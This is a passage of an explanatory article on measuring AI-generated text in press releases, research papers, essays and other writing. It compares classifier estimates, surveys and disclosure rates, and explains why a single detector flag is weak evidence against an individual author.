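Evidence on comments from the public is thinner. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* tested 144 comments sent to the US communications regulator about two proposals. The Pangram classifier labelled 131 fully human and two fully AI-generated. Most of the 144 came from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, so the result doesn't show how common AI text is in mass letter-writing campaigns, where AI would be most useful.

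### Did AI use level off in late 2023?

Liang and colleagues found that estimated AI use grew rapidly from early 2023 in all four of their collections, then levelled off later that year. They suggest two main explanations. The people and firms most willing to use AI may all have started by then, or use may have kept growing while newer models and more careful editing made AI text harder to detect.

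The levelling-off was less uniform than the paper's summary implies. The job postings end in October 2023, only three months after the peak. The UN estimate rose from 10.1% to 13.7% over the following year, an increase of nearly half after subtracting the 2.5% baseline. Complaints rose from 15.3% to 17.7%. Only the press releases on Newswire and PRNewswire were flat, and those data cover just the nine months from December 2023 to September 2024.

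Newer models are probably not the main reason the press-release estimates levelled off. In the preprint, the team repeated the analysis with AI text from newer versions of GPT-4. The estimates rose slightly, but the curves kept the same shape. The levelling-off also began before April 2024, when scientists started to drop words such as "delve", according to Geng and Trotta. Saturation is therefore the better explanation for that period, though the test didn't cover models from other companies or AI drafts that people had heavily edited.

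Later data show that any saturation was limited to certain kinds of writing. AI text in Swedish motions and national opinion pages was still rare in late 2023 and has since increased several-fold. On the web, the share of .com pages that Pew Research Center flagged more than doubled between early 2024 and early 2026, and Graphite's figure for new articles levelled off only in early 2025.

The later evidence on company writing is mostly a count of one phrase. The Decoder's *Corporate America's favorite ChatGPT phrase doubled twice since 2024* reports that Barron's, a financial newspaper, searched press releases, company filings and call transcripts for variations on "It's not just a ___, it's a ___". Use of the phrase doubled twice in a row from 2024. Fortune (2026) puts the 2025 total at 208 documents, a tiny fraction of what companies publish. The phrase could also have spread because newer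 models use it more often, with no change in how many companies use AI.

It is therefore still unclear whether AI text in press releases has increased since September 2024. Running one current classifier on releases from the same services for every year since 2021 would help settle this.

### Templates, shared authorship and formal style

Most press releases end with a standard description of the company, and many include a standard legal warning about forecasts. If such passages make up 30% of the sentences and contain no AI text, an estimate of 16.5% for whole releases understates the AI share of the remaining text, which is about 24%. Estimates can also overstate how much new text models write. If a company has ChatGPT rewrite its standard description, every later release contains AI text, even if staff write all the news themselves. Researchers can avoid both errors by counting a repeated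 passage only once, in the year it first appeared.

A company may use one template for a thousand job postings, just as a site may for its webpages, so researchers should group documents by publisher when they calculate the margin of error.

Formal writing by people can resemble AI text. In tests on purely human text, Liang's method estimated an AI share of 2.1% to 2.9% for press releases and 2.5% for UN releases, compared with 0.6% to 2.0% for job postings. New subjects can add to the error because the four-collection study used the frequencies of all words, not just adjectives as in the group's peer-review study. Companies wrote much more about AI after 2022, which could explain part of the gap in estimated AI share on PRNewswire between science and technology releases (16.8%) and the "other" category (11.4%).

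How researchers collect documents also affects their estimates. PRNewswire mainly serves large companies, while PRWeb is cheaper and attracts smaller ones, so neither represents corporate writing as a whole. If small firms moved from one service to the other, the estimates for both could change even if no firm changed how it writes. The newspaper team started with 6,175 newspaper websites and kept the 1,528 that were reachable and had a working news feed. Papers without a working feed may use AI at a different rate.

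Translation may explain some regional differences in estimated AI use. The estimated share of AI-written text was about 20% for UN teams in Latin America and the Caribbean, compared with 11% to 14% in other regions. The study covered only English-language press releases, and some of these teams may have written in Spanish and used a model to translate. Comparing the English and Spanish versions of the same releases would help show whether the teams used models to translate or to draft.

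Several people usually work on an official document. A company's press officer or outside agency may draft a release, an executive may add a quotation, and lawyers may revise the result. These revisions can hide AI use. Thai and colleagues found that expert editing usually lowered the AI score of machine-written text. AI text can also enter a document without the named author's knowledge. The newspaper team found an AI-generated quotation in an article labelled human-written, and someone had probably sent the quotation to the reporter.

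A flagged release therefore shows how the text reads, not who used which tool, so Irons's term for what the classifiers measure, "AI-like text", is more accurate than "AI use". According to CommPRO, nearly 60% of investor-relations staff in a 2025 survey said they use AI in their work, although models wrote at most 4.5% of new disclosure text the year before. Both figures can be right, because a company whose staff use AI to prepare for analysts' questions but write every report themselves would count only in the survey. If an outside agency drafted the reports with ChatGPT, the text could be flagged even though no employee had used ChatGPT.

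## Checking an estimate against other evidence, and reporting it

Even a perfect estimate of how much text is AI-written would not show how many people use language models. Using a model for research, outlining or light correction may leave no trace in the text, and one heavy user can account for many flagged documents.

### Shares of authors, documents and words

Suppose ten people produce 100 reports in a year. One of them has a model write 20 reports of 200 words each. The other nine produce 80 reports of 1,000 words each. Of these nine, three have a model write a single 200-word passage, two use a model only for research, and four don't use one.

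| Quantity | Share |
|---|---|
| Authors who use a model | 60% |
| Authors whose reports contain AI text | 40% |
| Reports that contain AI text | 23% |
| Words that a model wrote | 5.5% |

A perfect classifier could give the last three figures but not the first.

The admissions essays that Isley and colleagues studied show a similar gap. In 2024, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 45.1% of applicants. Across 2023 and 2024, applicants with any flagged essays had 2.32 flagged essays on average. If that average held in 2024 and every applicant submitted five essays, GPTZero flagged only about 21% of essays that year.

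### One group of students, measured three ways

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) compares records of AI use, survey answers and classifier results for the same people. In spring 2025, 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it. Contractor and Reyes allowed about half of them, chosen at random, to use AI and gave them a ChatGPT account that recorded their prompts. About a week later, they asked all the students whether they had used AI. They also ran the classifier Pangram 4 on the essays.

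Allowing students to use AI raised the share who used it by 66 percentage points according to the account logs, and by 61 points according to the students' own answers. It raised the share of text that Pangram flagged by only 22 points, from 6.6% to about 29%.

The survey figure is much higher than the classifier's mainly because many students used ChatGPT without putting much of its text in their essays. A research assistant read the logs and found that 61% of users had worked with ChatGPT on their own essays, for example by asking it to explain concepts. Pangram flagged 21% of this group's text. It flagged 57% of the text from students who also had ChatGPT do some of the work, and 86% from those who simply had it do the work, though there were only seven students in this last group. Underreporting can't explain why the survey figure is higher, because it makes that figure too low.

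Partial use also seems common outside the experiment. In the student survey for *Co-Writing with AI* (2026), 75% said they habitually used AI in written assessments, but more than half of these users used it in only one or two of five writing stages.

The Middlebury students were less open about having ChatGPT write for them than about using it at all. In the logs, 29% of those allowed to use AI had it draft text, but only 17% reported doing so. For editing, the figures were 23% and 14%. Some students may have forgotten the details after a week.

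Pangram flagged 6.6% of the text from the group forbidden to use AI, equivalent to about seven whole essays out of 104. False positives probably explain little of this. When the same group wrote another essay a week later, without AI or any other resources, Pangram flagged 0.3% of the text. The comparison isn't exact, because students had only 20 minutes for the second essay and wrote it from memory. In the first session, some students may have copied AI summaries from search results. Some may also have broken the rule, though only 1% admitted it.

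People may hide more of their AI use when they expect disapproval. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid people on two online platforms to fill in a survey, then asked whether they had used AI and told them the answer would not affect their pay. They also checked for suspicious copying and pasting, such as pasting in an answer to every open question, rather than using a text classifier. None of the 150 participants on Prolific admitted using AI, but five had suspicious records. On Mechanical Turk, 19 of 49 admitted it, and 41 either admitted it or had suspicious records. Some of these people may not have used AI, since Xu and Malkin had no independent proof of who did.

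The admissions essays are a more extreme case. From 2023, every applicant signed a statement that they had not used generative AI, yet GPTZero flagged more than half of the applicants in 2025.

### Surveys and disclosures by researchers

*Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* cites surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers said they use AI in their research. These figures cover more than writing. In an early 2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, described in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, 38% used AI for proofreading and 17% for help with formatting and submitting articles. Formatting adds no AI-written prose to a paper, and proofreading may add very little.

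Few researchers disclose AI use in their papers unless they are asked to. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025) used a language model to search papers' text for disclosures. According to *Lexical Diffusion*, it found them in 76 of about 75,000 papers published since 2023, or 0.1%. *Lexical Diffusion* found disclosures in 4.4% of articles in an ophthalmology journal. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found that the share of engineering articles with a disclosure rose from zero before 2023 to 3.7% in 2025. Most of those disclosures were in Elsevier articles, probably because Elsevier asks authors for a separate declaration.

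*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found AI disclosure statements in 64% of submissions to ICLR and 40% of papers at EMNLP, two computer science conferences with disclosure policies. But 95 of the ICLR submissions contained exactly the same statement, which suggests that some authors copied a standard text instead of describing what they did.

Disclosures of AI use and classifier flags often identify different papers. In *AI and the research assistant*, Fourie (2026) ran a classifier trained on economics writing on economics working papers. It flagged only about one in seven of the papers that disclosed AI use, and only about one in eight flagged papers had a disclosure. The main reason is that about four in five disclosures covered work such as coding, data preparation or analysis, which needn't affect the prose. Disclosing papers are therefore a poor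 test of a classifier's sensitivity. Ignoring false positives, a researcher who took one in seven as the sensitivity would estimate a prevalence of 70% from a flagged share of 10%.

Counting only disclosures of help with writing gives a fairer comparison. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* found 15 such disclosures among 7,251 articles in the journal *JAMA Network Open*, and the classifier Originality.ai flagged six of the 15. With so few articles, the true rate at which it flags articles with these disclosures could be from 16% to 68%. The classifier flagged 195 articles in all, and 97% of them had no such disclosure, although the journal requires it.

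Authors may also be more willing to disclose minor uses. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* reports that about 80% of authors who disclosed AI use mentioned proofreading or editing, while about 3.5% mentioned generating text. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* cites a 2025 survey by *Nature* in which 17% of mid-career researchers said they had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it.

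### Economics papers with no disclosed writing help

Askitas compared estimated and self-reported AI use in discussion papers from IZA, a labour economics institute in Bonn. Of the papers submitted after March 2023, 5.3% mentioned generative AI tools, while the estimates of AI use in abstracts were 16% and 19%. Askitas attributes the gap to weak incentives to disclose, unclear rules and the stigma of using AI.

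The 5.3% includes papers that study AI, so it doesn't really measure self-reported use. A targeted search for disclosures of help with writing found none. If the estimates are right, the gap between estimated and disclosed use is therefore larger than it appears. Even the 16%, the better supported of the two estimates, is only a rough guide to how many authors failed to disclose.

### Biomedical papers with a control group from 2021

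In *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature* (2026), Richard She ran Pangram on the text of papers from 13 biomedical journals, excluding their methods sections. Pangram classified all 1,000 papers in a random sample from 2021 as human-written. It found almost no AI text in papers from 2022 to 2024, but flagged at least one passage in 12.4% of papers from 2025.

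Pangram labelled six of 5,077 papers fully AI-generated. None of the six included a disclosure of AI use, although the journals required one. The study doesn't report how many of the other flagged papers had disclosures. Even if 39% of fully AI-generated papers had disclosures, a sample of six would contain none about 5% of the time.

The six papers also show that AI text can cluster in particular laboratories. Their senior authors had published 18 other papers in 2025, and Pangram labelled only two of these fully human. If AI text were spread evenly across laboratories, it would have labelled about 16 fully human. Counting papers is therefore a poor way to estimate how many laboratories use AI. The clustering is also evidence against random false positives, but these laboratories might write in a style that Pangram mistakes for AI. Running Pangram on their papers from before ChatGPT would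 test that.

The near absence of AI text before 2025 is harder to explain. The Scholarly Kitchen's *How the AI Debate Has Changed in Just a Few Short Years* (2025) describes a study by Daniel Evanko of the American Association for Cancer Research, in which Pangram found AI text in 23% of abstracts submitted to cancer journals in 2024. Publication delays explain some of the difference, since many papers published in 2024 were already a year or more old. Authors may also use AI more for abstracts than for the rest of a paper, and the 13 journals include some of the most selective in biology.

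The Scholarly Kitchen reports that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed AI use. This is evidence of underreporting only if the percentage is of authors whose abstracts were flagged. If it is of all authors, it could be close to the share of abstracts flagged.

### A checklist for estimates

The left column lists what researchers should report with an estimate and what readers should look for. The right column applies the list to the biomedical study.

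| What to report | The 12.4% figure for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Quantity and unit: what counts as AI text, and whether the share is of authors, documents or words | Papers with at least one passage that Pangram flagged |
| Sampling: where the documents came from, how many there were and what the researchers left out | 13 journals, two of which supplied over 1,000 papers each; no methods sections; sampling error of about 1 point either way |
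| Classifier, version and threshold | Pangram at its standard threshold; no version number |
| Pre-launch flagged share, with its interval and subgroups | 0 of 1,000 papers from 2021, so probably below 0.3%; no breakdown by country or journal |
| Source of the sensitivity figure | Test on sections of 10 papers that four models had rewritten from scratch; no lightly edited text |
| Corrected and uncorrected results | Uncorrected only |
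| Assumptions about drift | False-positive rate the same in 2025 as in 2021 |
| Funding and ties to classifier makers | No competing interests; three Pangram staff helped to arrange access |

The false-positive rate is the strongest part of this estimate. Pangram flagged 26% of papers from Chinese institutions and 7.4% of those from American ones, but the study doesn't give separate false-positive rates for the two groups. Even if only 50 of the 2021 papers came from China, finding no flags among them would make a false-positive rate above 6% unlikely for Chinese papers. False positives could then explain only a small part of the 26%.

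The sensitivity is much less certain. In the test, Pangram flagged every section by three of the models as fully AI-generated, but only seven of ten abstracts by the fourth, GPT-5.1. AI text that authors have revised, or their own text edited with AI, would be harder to detect. If Pangram catches between 50% and 100% of papers with AI passages, the true share is between about 12% and 25%. A fair summary would be that Pangram flagged AI text in 12.4% of 2025 papers from 13 journals and in none of 1,000 papers from 2021, and that the true share for 2025 could be twice as high.

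Other studies show how to fill the gaps in the checklist. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* states that all its results come from Pangram 2. Visokay and colleagues disclose that Pangram gave them free credits but did not direct their research decisions or review their work before release.

### Why an estimate doesn't justify action against one author

Suppose an editor wants to act on a single flag. The chance that the flag is wrong depends on the prevalence $p$, the false-positive rate $F$ and the sensitivity $S$:

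$$\text{share of flags that are false}=\frac{(1-p)F}{pS+(1-p)F}$$

The table assumes that the classifier flags 80% of AI-written documents. Both false-positive rates in the table are compatible with the classifier flagging none of 1,000 human-written papers.

| Prevalence | False flags if the false-positive rate is 0.01% | False flags if it is 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 3% |
| 1% | 1% | 27% |
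| 0.1% | 11% | 79% |

For a survey, it hardly matters which false positive rate is right. If 10% of papers contain AI text, the classifier would flag 8.0% of papers at the lower rate and 8.3% at the higher one. The rate matters much more to an author whose paper is flagged. In a group where only 1% of papers contain AI text, the chance that the flag is wrong is 1% at the lower rate and 27% at the higher one.

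The chance that a flag is wrong depends on how common AI text is among similar documents. Richard She found very few papers with AI text in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, so a flag on a paper there is more likely to be wrong than one in a journal where AI text is common. An editor who used the average prevalence of 12.4% for every journal would be too confident about flags in the most selective ones.

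A classifier's result for the same document can also change between tests. Requarth reports that James Taranto of the *Wall Street Journal* used Pangram's website to check three *Journal* opinion pieces that the newspaper study had flagged. This time, Pangram classified one as fully human, one as 44% AI and one as fully AI. The website may have been running a newer version of Pangram than the study used.

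Even a correct flag doesn't show that someone broke a rule. A journal may allow AI editing, or a co-author may have used AI without telling the others. *Disclosure is not documentation* cites work on editorial policies according to which detectors are unsuitable as the sole basis for misconduct decisions. Requarth notes that Originality.ai's terms of service forbid using its results for any purpose that could have a legal or material effect on a person.

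A school that suspects a student of using a language model needs evidence about that student. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) recommends combining take-home assignments with supervised writing, so that teachers can compare the two. A large difference would be a reason to ask the student how they wrote the essay, though students may also write worse under time pressure.
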